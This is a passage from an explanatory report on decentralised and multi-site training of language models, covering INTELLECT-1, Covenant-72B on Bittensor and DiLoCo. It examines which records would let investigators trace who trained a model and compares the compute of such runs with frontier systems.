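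Each node also kept its latest checkpoint of the model in memory and offered it to nodes joining the run. Nodes copied checkpoints to disk and uploaded them to remote storage, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*. The copies on rented machines probably disappeared when the rentals ended. If one survived, an investigator could compare it with the intermediate checkpoints that Prime Intellect published to tie the machine to the run and estimate when it took part.

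Records of the original distributed run would not cover the later work that produced the final chat model. After the run ended, Prime Intellect refined the model with Arcee AI, a company that had contributed to the run. They carried out 16 rounds of training on example answers and eight on preferences between answers, then merged the best candidates.

### The network company and the model-hosting site

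All the nodes communicated over Tailscale, a commercial virtual private network that encrypts traffic between a chosen set of machines. Tailscale (2025) warns customers that the service doesn't make them anonymous. The company can't read their traffic, but it knows who they are, what their machines are called, which addresses they use, and which machines connect to each other and when. It would have to hand over this information in response to a valid legal request. Internet providers can also see how much data passes between two machines, though not what it contains.

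This could let an investigator map all the machines in the run using one company's records. But if Prime Intellect set up the network under its own account, as seems likely, the login would lead to Prime Intellect and not to the 30 contributors.

Some of the records of which machines were on the network may also be gone. Tailscale's *Logging overview*, which describes practice in early 2026, says the machines at both ends of a connection log when it opens and closes, so an entry missing from one log can be detected by checking the other. Customers can turn this logging off. More detailed traffic records exist only if a customer on one of the more expensive plans switches them on. The log of changes to a network's settings, which should show when someone added a machine, goes back 90 days. If the same limit applied in 2024, Prime Intellect lost access to the entries for the first day of INTELLECT-1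 on about 8 January 2025 and those for the last day by about 20 February, unless it had saved them elsewhere.

Hugging Face may have held another set of traces, because the training data came from there too. Under the code's instructions, users log in to the site and download the data. One example fetches only the files worker 5 would need in a 12-worker run. If the contributors' nodes did the same, a download log could show when and from what address each one downloaded its share. But all the nodes may have used one account, and the site may not have kept such logs for long.

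### The contributors' names

The public dashboard showed a map of the nodes and a leaderboard of participants, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Contributors could therefore get credit under any name they chose. In the technical report, Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors. Five are recognisable organisations: Arcee AI, Autonolas, Hugging Face, Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis. Most of the other 21 appear under online handles, and a few of those names could belong to either a person or a company.

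The three public lists don't quite agree. The model's page names 28 contributors, including Prime Intellect. The launch announcement names seven partners, two of which (Akash and Schelling AI) appear on neither of the later lists. None of the lists accounts for all 30. The differences may be trivial, such as a contributor who changed names or a partner who dropped out, but nobody could settle them from public sources. Prime Intellect could probably settle them from its rental accounts, at least for contributors who came through its platform.

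### Many machines, one coordinator

Soon after the run finished, the newsletter Import AI (2024) argued that distributed training would make many things in AI policy harder. A cloud company can easily track a customer with 5,000 chips, but tracking everyone who has 100 is far harder, and those people could now train models together. The argument holds for anyone who watches cloud companies for signs of a large run, because INTELLECT-1 had 112 chips at its peak and many of its hosts may have seen only eight of them.

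Kryś and colleagues use INTELLECT-1 as their example of decentralised training, but it is a less convincing example for tracing. The hardware was decentralised but the records were not, because one company, Prime Intellect, chose the data, wrote the software, admitted the nodes and monitored them for six weeks. An investigator who started from the published model would have gone to Prime Intellect first, and might have needed the hosts only to check the company's account.

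Prime Intellect also found it hard to do without a central list of members. Keiblinger and colleagues report that the company's earlier internal attempts at its networking library let nodes join or leave at any moment, which created more possible failures than the team could handle. In the version that worked, a "master" program tracks every node, the order of the ring and the speed of the connections, and admits new nodes only at set points. The updates don't pass through it. The master also compares a short fingerprint of each node's copy of the shared weights, to catch any copy that has gone wrong. A coordinator who logged those fingerprints could later show which nodes had held a particular version of the model. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that a coordinator needs much of this information to keep a run going.

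Prime Intellect wanted people to see INTELLECT-1. Its *INTELLECT-1 Release* presented the run as proof that large-scale training was no longer confined to large corporations, and invited others to join in. The company was also building a marketplace for the kind of machines the run used. A coordinator with something to hide could run the same membership store, save nothing from it and publish no dashboard. An investigator might then have to start with one host's traffic log and use the addresses in it to find the others.

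## What can be traced when anyone may join a run?

Prime Intellect admitted each machine to INTELLECT-1, so it could have listed them all later. In a permissionless run, the organiser may never learn who the contributors are. The largest documented example is the SparseLoCo run that produced Covenant-72B. Strangers trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens in return for cryptocurrency, under rules written by the company Covenant AI. By the usual formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls it a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, and finds the way it was trained more unusual than the model itself.

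### One round of Covenant-72B

The run started on 12 September 2025, according to Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One*. The TAO Daily, a trade news site, reported its completion on 23 January 2026. The run took place on Bittensor, a network built around a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers copy and check so that nobody can quietly change an old entry. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each a marketplace for one kind of AI work, and Covenant AI ran subnet 3.

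To join, a contributor with the required eight or more B200 chips registered an identifier on the blockchain and opened a storage folder, or bucket, with the internet company Cloudflare. The contributor then posted the bucket's location and a key for reading it on the blockchain, where anyone could see them. A round went as follows:

1. Every worker starts from the same shared model and trains its copy for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, on text that the system assigns to it.
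2. The worker compresses its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploads the result, about 2 gigabytes, to its own bucket.
3. A program called the validator checks and scores the uploads.
4. The validator publishes a list of the ones to use, at most 20.
5. All the workers download the listed updates, average them and apply the average, so that everyone holds the same model again.

Everything after the first step took about 70 seconds. The scoring system, Gauntlet, has to work without trusting anyone. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator runs cheap checks on many workers, such as whether the upload arrived on time and whether the worker's copy of the model is in step with its own. For a few workers in each round, it also measures how much the update helps:

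score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the shared weights, Δ the worker's pseudo-gradient, β a small step size and D a small sample of text. A positive score means the update improved the model. Single scores are noisy, so Gauntlet converts them into a running rating, using a method designed for ranking game players. To catch workers who copy someone else's update, the validator measures the score again on the text it assigned to that worker, because only an honest update should help more on that text than on a random sample.

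On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round, and the validator used the updates from 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues wanted this surplus because a spare worker could immediately replace one that dropped out. But an estimate of the model's training compute based on bills would be too high, because the active workers did about 44% more training than went into the model.

Delays would distort it further. Each worker processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 11.8 million tokens per round. At that rate, 16.9 workers would need about 5,500 rounds to process 1.1 trillion tokens, or 81 days at 21 minutes per round. The run lasted up to 133 days. The validator probably caused some of the difference, because it had out-of-memory problems and left workers out of step when it failed. If every active machine was rented for the whole run, the bills would cover about 2.4 times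 as much machine time as the accepted updates needed.

### Who held the records

| Record | Who held it | What it can prove | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, wallets, bucket locations | The blockchain, open to anyone | Which pseudonym took part, and when | Gives no name or place |
| Scores and rewards | The blockchain, with details in the validator's logs | How useful the validator judged each worker to be | Neither is a count of FLOP |
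| Uploaded updates | Each contributor's bucket, and anyone who copied it | Which worker changed the weights, and how | Contributors could delete them |
| Storage accounts and any access logs | Cloudflare | Payment details and internet addresses behind each bucket | Customers can fake details, and logs may expire |
| Bills and traffic for each machine | The company or person hosting it | That the machine existed and was busy | Nothing on the blockchain names the host |
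| Code, data, checkpoints, validator's logs | Covenant AI, with some of it public | Who organised the run, and what each worker was told to do | Unpublished logs last as long as the company likes |

Surprisingly for a run with so little central control, every worker needed a storage bucket from Cloudflare. Lidin and colleagues list this dependence on one company as a disadvantage, because an outage there would stop everyone. For an investigator, it could be the best lead. The public ledger records where each bucket was, so a single legal request might produce the account details behind all the pseudonyms, though those details could be false, as with any cloud customer. Contributors to another run could also spread their buckets across several companies, because the design needs only a common type of storage that many companies sell.

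The machine's host would have seen much less than a host in INTELLECT-1, whose traffic logs could lead to the other nodes, because this run's traffic went to and from Cloudflare. About 2 gigabytes would have left the machine every 21 minutes, and roughly 31 would have come in if the worker downloaded all the other accepted updates in full. (That download would take eight minutes on the 500-megabit link that Lidin and colleagues assume for each node, so the limit may have applied to each of the eight chips rather than to the whole node.) An investigator who began with one host could still find the rest of the run, but only through Cloudflare or the blockchain.

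The uploads could directly link a customer's work to the finished model, a link that was missing in the single-provider case. Each round moves the shared weights by the scaled average of the accepted updates, so someone with two consecutive versions of the model, the validator's list and the uploads could redo the calculation and confirm which workers' updates had changed the weights. Covenant AI published some intermediate checkpoints. The accepted uploads for the whole run would total about 180 terabytes, and it is unclear whether anyone kept them. During the run, however, anyone could have copied them with the public keys, including a researcher or a government agency with no power over the contributors.

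### What the blockchain proves

Bittensor's ledger is easy to study from outside. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, downloaded 6.66 million daily snapshots covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. A wallet is the cryptographic key pair that holds a participant's tokens. Each snapshot gave the date and the wallet's reward, performance score and stake, which is the tokens it had locked up as a deposit. An investigator would need a court order to get comparable records for a rented cluster.

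The ledger is good evidence of when a pseudonym took part, but poorer evidence of how much it contributed. Covenant AI could not count tokens exactly, because workers sent in only pseudo-gradients and were free to speed up their own code. It estimated the total from the number of workers, the expected batch size and the number of steps, with a correction for failed uploads. The figure of 1.1 trillion tokens and the run's FLOP count are therefore both estimates.

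Rewards are not a reliable measure of how much computing power each worker contributed. Across Bittensor's subnets, Lui and Sun found that workers' rewards correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake, but at only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. Rewards may have tracked performance more closely in Covenant-72B, because Lui and Sun's data end before an overhaul of the reward system in February 2025 and Gauntlet bases rewards on its own scores. They would still not be proportional to performance, because the published version of Gauntlet squares the scores before dividing the rewards. If scores were proportional to computing power, a worker with ten units of power would earn 100 units of reward, while ten workers with one unit each would earn 10 in total.

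That rule gives contributors a reason not to split their machines among many identifiers, but it doesn't stop them, so it is hard to tell how many people took part in the run. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identifiers whose updates went into the model. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because they tracked only identifiers, and an identifier can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can register several, so the true number could also be lower than 70. Counting wallets would account for changes of owner, but not for people who use more than one wallet.

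A blockchain also protects a score only after someone has posted it. Validators' influence depends on their stake, and in over half the subnets Lui and Sun examined, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. A small group could therefore agree on false scores, and the blockchain would preserve them. An investigator would want to check the scores against the uploads or the hosts' bills.

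None of this gives a legal name or a country. Bittensor's founding paper, which Lui and Sun quote, advertises that miners (its word for workers) "can exist globally and anonymously". Apart from the Cloudflare accounts, the most likely way to learn a contributor's name is through their financial transactions. A contributor has to pay for machines with eight expensive chips and will probably want to sell the tokens, often through an exchange that has to identify its customers. Once someone connects a wallet to a person, the public ledger shows everything that wallet did.

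### Checked workers and approved workers

Prime Intellect also opened its next project to strangers, but gave them a different job. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to improve the mathematics and coding of QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The strangers' machines only produced the attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems per round, and a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted made all the changes to the weights. The strangers' machines still did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

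Each worker had to save a short fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. To check an answer, a trusted validator ran the finished text through the model and compared the fingerprints, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. A worker that had secretly used a smaller model would fail the check, lose its place and pay a penalty. The system also chose each worker's problems by a formula that included the worker's address on a ledger, so each accepted file of answers was tied to one address.

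This is better evidence of work than a Gauntlet score. It shows that a particular model produced a particular text, and the length of that text gives the compute used. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter, so a million accepted tokens from this model represent at least 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the files and the ledger survive, an investigator can add up each pseudonym's share of the compute.

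When a worker signed up for INTELLECT-2, its software also sent its internet address and a description of its hardware to a central directory, which only Prime Intellect's own systems could read. Covenant-72B's public records contain no such information. The servers that distributed the model used a list of active workers' addresses to block everyone else. Prime Intellect could therefore have matched ledger addresses to internet addresses, although the system's heartbeat records expired automatically and the company may not have kept the rest. Jaghouar and colleagues planned to replace the directory with one shared among the workers, which would remove the central record. They publicly thanked 18 contributors, mostly by their online handles.

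In a case like this, the question of who trained the model has several answers. QwQ-32B's developer did the earlier and much larger part of the training, Prime Intellect ran the cluster, and the contributors supplied most of the computing for the last stage, which is the only stage the ledger covers.

The Psyche project from Nous Research was more cautious. Its Consilience model has 40 billion parameters, and the first run used 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Lidin and colleagues, only approved contributors could take part, so somebody must have had a list of them. The list may contain only cryptographic keys, but approval usually involves some contact between the parties, and an email or contract can identify a person when a key cannot. Participants also exchanged compressed updates at every step, whereas Covenant-72B's workers did so every 30 steps, so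 there were many more exchanges for network logs to record.

### From a shared run to a contest

Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, said its work on decentralised training would continue elsewhere, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and promised a trillion-parameter model. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that it started with a 0.9-billion-parameter model, launched on 13 April.

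Teutonic works as a contest. Anyone can download the current best model, the "king", train it further in private and submit the result. In each duel, the validators test both models on the same passages of text, and the challenger becomes king only if its loss is lower by a statistically convincing margin. The first full competition ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. The resulting model's Hugging Face page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king. The best model was king number 191 and has 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in its name.

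This leaves a less complete record for tracing than Covenant-72B. Contestants chose their own data, hardware and training time, and had to submit only finished weights. Nobody can calculate the FLOP from 6ND, because D, the number of training tokens, is missing for every king. The challengers who lost the other 1,960 duels used compute that went into no winning model. The sequence of kings can show which pseudonym submitted which version, and comparing two neighbouring versions shows what changed, but not how much work the change took.

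A contestant doesn't need DiLoCo or slow links, however. The simplest way to compete is to rent some machines in one data centre, which leaves the same kinds of billing records and telemetry as the single-provider case. The investigator would just have to repeat that search for up to 191 winners. The subnet's next model may be much larger. greyAll's Hugging Face page *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting file with about 110 billion parameters, all still random.

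### A model that nobody holds

Anyone can download Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I. Alexander Long, of the company Pluralis Research, wants to prevent usable copies of a model from existing outside the network that trained it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that each participant hold only some of the weights, so that assembling a usable copy would take more computing than training the model again. Participants would earn credentials for using the model, in proportion to the work they contribute, and could sell them. The restriction protects the value of those credentials, because anyone with a full copy could run it more cheaply in a data centre.

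Long expects payment to attract enormous amounts of hardware. Bitcoin mining drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about a seventieth as much. The comparison shows that people will run hardware on a huge scale if paid. But it makes the proposal look more feasible than it is, because Bitcoin miners hardly need to communicate with one another, while machines that split a model's layers between them must do so constantly.

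Long argues that Protocol Learning would make advanced AI safer overall. A few companies would no longer control the best models, and competitors would have reason to pool their machines instead of racing. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws. Nobody could remove a model's safeguards in private, because nobody would have the weights. This last argument is the strongest, but it depends on a way to keep the weights unextractable, which Long leaves to later work. The argument about racing is more doubtful, since the companies with the biggest clusters would have to prefer a share in a common model to a model of their own.

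Long also raises the main objection, the "No-Off Problem", and considers it the greatest long-term risk of the idea. A few people can shut down a data centre, but a model spread over a paid network keeps running as long as enough participants stay, and each of them loses income by leaving. *Position Paper* (Long, 2024), a workshop version of the argument, accepts that decentralisation gets around centralised governance. Outsiders could use public data and code to examine the model, but not to learn whom to hold responsible for it. With thousands of pseudonymous part-owners, a court may have no one it could order to stop, and removing any one of them would achieve little.

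An investigator would also have no published weights to compare with a copy found on someone's machine. But a network that pays by contribution has to record contributions, so its pseudonymous ledger would probably be at least as detailed as Bittensor's. The ledger entries would be better evidence than the credentials, because a contributor can transfer credentials to someone who trained nothing.

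Besides the SparseLoCo variant that admits smaller machines, other systems are starting to split the model among workers. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for Bittensor in which each worker takes part of the model. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) trained separate blocks of a small text model, in one test using three machines connected over the public internet. Their coordinator still assembles the blocks into a complete model. Splitting the weights among workers is therefore much easier than ensuring that nobody can reassemble them.

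Bittensor offers some evidence on whether anyone can control a permissionless run. Dare accused Steeves of effectively controlling the network and of suspending the rewards paid to Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend them and admitted only to selling tokens in those subnets, which shifts rewards as any other holder's sale would. Steeves did not address the broader charge. Even on Steeves's account, one wealthy and well-known person could reduce what contributors earned, and contributors who work for pay can be expected to leave when it stops covering their costs.

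In the published design of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of accepted workers and the checkpoints that newcomers need. Whoever ran that validator could have halted the Covenant-72B run by switching it off, and would be the first person for an investigator to question. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralise those jobs as well.

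## How close do scattered runs come to frontier models?

Scattering a run matters for tracing only if the run can produce a model worth tracing. Runs that pool machines from many owners are still much smaller than frontier runs, which produce the most capable current models. Companies that spread a run over several of their own sites can train at frontier scale, but they are much easier to trace.

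### The gap in compute

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Where the machines were | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, main experiment (2023) | 0.15 billion | Under 0.3 trillion | Under 10²¹ | More than one region | Google DeepMind only |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to eight data centres in five countries | Contributors Prime Intellect admitted |
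| DiLoCo scaling study, largest model (2025) | 10 billion | 0.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | Google's machines, with slow links simulated | Google only |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Scattered over the internet | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Unknown places, with about 17 workers' updates used per round | Anyone |
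| Decoupled DiLoCo, failure tests (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Google's machines, with failures simulated | Google only |

The FLOP figures come from C = 6ND. Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest internet training runs up to that point at about a thousandth of the compute used for models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, also about a thousand times Covenant-72B's total.

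That may overstate the gap to other frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the company's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models took at most about 210 times as many operations as Covenant-72B. But Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, so a scattered run that matched a frontier lab's compute would probably still produce a weaker model unless its organisers had equally good methods.

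### What the models can do

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B, two other scattered models, and several models trained in ordinary clusters. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and random guessing would score about 25. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense.

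| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Scattered | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience, first run | Scattered | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Scattered | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 0.8 × 10²³ | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
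| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with just over half the compute, but it trailed on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. This is a good result for a training run among strangers, but the models it matched are old. Meta's LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scattering the training. Covenant-72B's contributors used newer data than Meta had, and their last 14 billion tokens were a richer mix that included example instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training recipes explain most of the differences, whichever model did better.

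A model's total training FLOPs can be a poor guide to its ability. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing. An investigator who estimated its compute from its scores would have arrived at a figure far too low, an error much larger than the small one expected from DiLoCo's inefficiency.

### The cost of more copies

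The best evidence on that inefficiency is the tuned comparison by Charles and colleagues, published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It covered seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight copies of the model. The researchers trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to tune the same way.

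The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data parallelism, so a negative number means that DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

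DiLoCo with one copy of the model runs at a single site, so it saves no communication between sites. It still beat data parallelism at every model size, which suggests that the occasional outer step with momentum helps by itself. With more copies, the copies drift apart, and the harm from this outweighs that benefit unless the model is large enough.

Charles and colleagues summarised the tuned results with power laws, where L is the loss and N the number of parameters:

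data parallelism: L ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

DiLoCo, four copies: L ≈ 19.762 × N^(−0.0992)

With four copies, DiLoCo starts from a higher loss than conventional training but improves slightly faster as the model grows. The two loss curves cross where N^0.0039 = 19.762/18.129, or at about 4 billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 2.5 billion for two copies and 10 billion for eight. The larger runs matched this prediction for two copies but not for four, which still did worse at 4 billion parameters and slightly worse again at 10 billion. The differences are small enough to be noise, but it is too early to assume that the penalty disappears in larger models.

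Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so by the first formula, making up for a 1.1% higher loss takes a model about 12% larger. Keeping the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also takes 12% more data, so total compute rises by about 25%. Epoch AI, also working from this study, estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to match its results. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies, so this is a rough guide.

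The study also simulated training a much larger model, with 405 billion parameters. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took a link of 324 gigabits a second with data parallelism. DiLoCo needed 34 gigabits a second when it synchronised every 100 steps and 13 when it synchronised every 300. A company can rent links like that between data centres, but few volunteers have them at home.

### How far the open internet could go

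Epoch AI expects better compression to keep bandwidth from being the main obstacle. Compared with INTELLECT-1's 8-bit exchanges, sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of them would make room for a model eight times larger on the same links. Such a model should also train on about eight times as many tokens, so the run could use 64 times as much compute. Sending updates while the chips keep working might double the model's size again, for another fourfold increase:

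6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would pass the EU's threshold. But this is a theoretical calculation, and Epoch AI warns that many of these techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination.

Finding enough chips looks harder. Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, runs at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The run's published settings suggest a much wider gap. Each worker processed 11.8 million tokens in about 20 minutes, or 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The 24 workers active in an average round would together have reached about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, nearly 3,000 times less than the data centre. At that pace per worker, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 2,700 workers with a total of about 22,000 B200 chips, not counting the efficiency lost by training more copies of the model.

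Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how much hardware a scattered one might attract. One of them, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A network that trained at that speed for 100 days would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to leading models of the GPT-4 generation. That estimate is generous, because protein simulations split into separate jobs that need little communication with one another.

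The second network is Bitcoin, whose mining equipment Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Long's comparison used Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts of power, which made the network look larger because AI hardware costs far more per watt than mining equipment. Both comparisons assume that a training network could pay its contributors as well as Bitcoin does.

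Based on these cases, Epoch AI thinks scattered runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025. Their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, scattered runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up by 2030, and thinks the fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

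Compute has grown more slowly between the best-documented runs. Covenant-72B finished 14 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which is about sixfold growth a year. At that rate the gap to the frontier would hardly close, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Teutonic's 2026 contest can't be used as a third data point because its FLOP total is unknown.

These networks could matter even if they don't catch up with frontier models. Epoch AI expects them to release less capable open models, and points out that rules enforced through large data centres would not cover models of that size.

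### Companies with several sites

Frontier companies, by contrast, have plenty of chips but not enough power in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect such clusters across regions.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme case, a single run drawing 10 gigawatts. It places data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP a second. At 30% utilisation for 100 days:

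2 × 10²² × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The plan doesn't even use DiLoCo. The sites would run ordinary data parallelism and exchange full gradients at every step, as follows:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, training takes about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds.
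3. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange must finish within a quarter of a second.
4. Light needs only 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the fibre, so nearly all of that time is available for sending data.
5. Links of 6 million gigabits a second would complete the exchange in about 0.22 seconds.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, yet the whole network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres. Permits in many states, more points of failure and more complicated engineering would be bigger obstacles than cost. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the biggest single campuses they can and to split runs only when they must, probably at scales above 10 gigawatts.

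Some companies have already trained models across multiple sites. *multicluster training*, an online reference page, quotes Thomas Kurian of Google as saying that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 chips in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed it measured in a single data centre.

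Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over much slower links, of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Training went more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. Gemma 4 models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally. In the paper's simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth required from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

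Failure tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* support the claim that the method preserves model quality. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests both without failures and with the failures expected among 1.2 million chips. Conventional training scored 70.1% without failures and 69.7% with them. The method also preserved quality in mixture-of-experts models, a design many of the largest models share, which use only part of their weights for each token. But the biggest run in these tests was about the size of INTELLECT-1's or smaller, so the evidence at frontier scale is still indirect.

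In November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters across a far greater distance, using two clusters about 9,000 miles apart and a link of 25 gigabits a second between them. The distance adds little delay, since light crosses that much fibre in less than a tenth of a second. The link's capacity matters more, because sending one full set of gradients at 2 bytes per number would take about 20 seconds. Exchanging them uncompressed at every step would probably have left the chips idle for much of the run.

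When one company trains a model across many sites, it holds all the records, so a court could request them from a single source. This makes such runs far easier to trace than Covenant-72B. In Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, a Google system called Pathways allocates the machines and controls the data flow for every worker, and the software can save consistent checkpoints of the entire run. The company could still delete or falsify those records, as it could with a single data centre.

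### Reinforcement learning scatters more easily

These comparisons all concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Frontier developers also spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. This stage suits scattered machines better than pre-training does, and Prime Intellect let strangers contribute compute to it in INTELLECT-2.

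Machines in pre-training have to keep syncing their copies of the model, but most machines in reinforcement learning only produce attempts at problems. The attempts don't depend on each other, and if a machine drops out, the run loses only that machine's unfinished attempts.

The attempts are also small. If each were 10,000 tokens long, at 4 bytes a token, the 4,096 attempts in one round of INTELLECT-2 would total about 160 megabytes across all workers, not counting the fingerprints used to check them. A single worker in Covenant-72B uploaded 2 gigabytes per round. A machine that only generates text also needs less memory, because it doesn't have to store the optimiser's running averages. A 32-billion-parameter model then takes about 64 gigabytes instead of 384.

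Sending new weights to the workers is still slow. A 64-gigabyte copy takes about 17 minutes to download over a 500-megabit line. But according to Epoch AI, workers can often keep producing attempts while the next version downloads, using a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

Finally, generating the attempts takes up most of the machine time. Generation needs fewer operations per token than the backward pass but takes longer, because the chip has to keep fetching the weights from memory as it writes tokens one at a time. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from, such as those in which every answer was right, so it needed more attempts from the workers. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating machines. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so nobody has yet shown that scattered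 training works as well at that scale.

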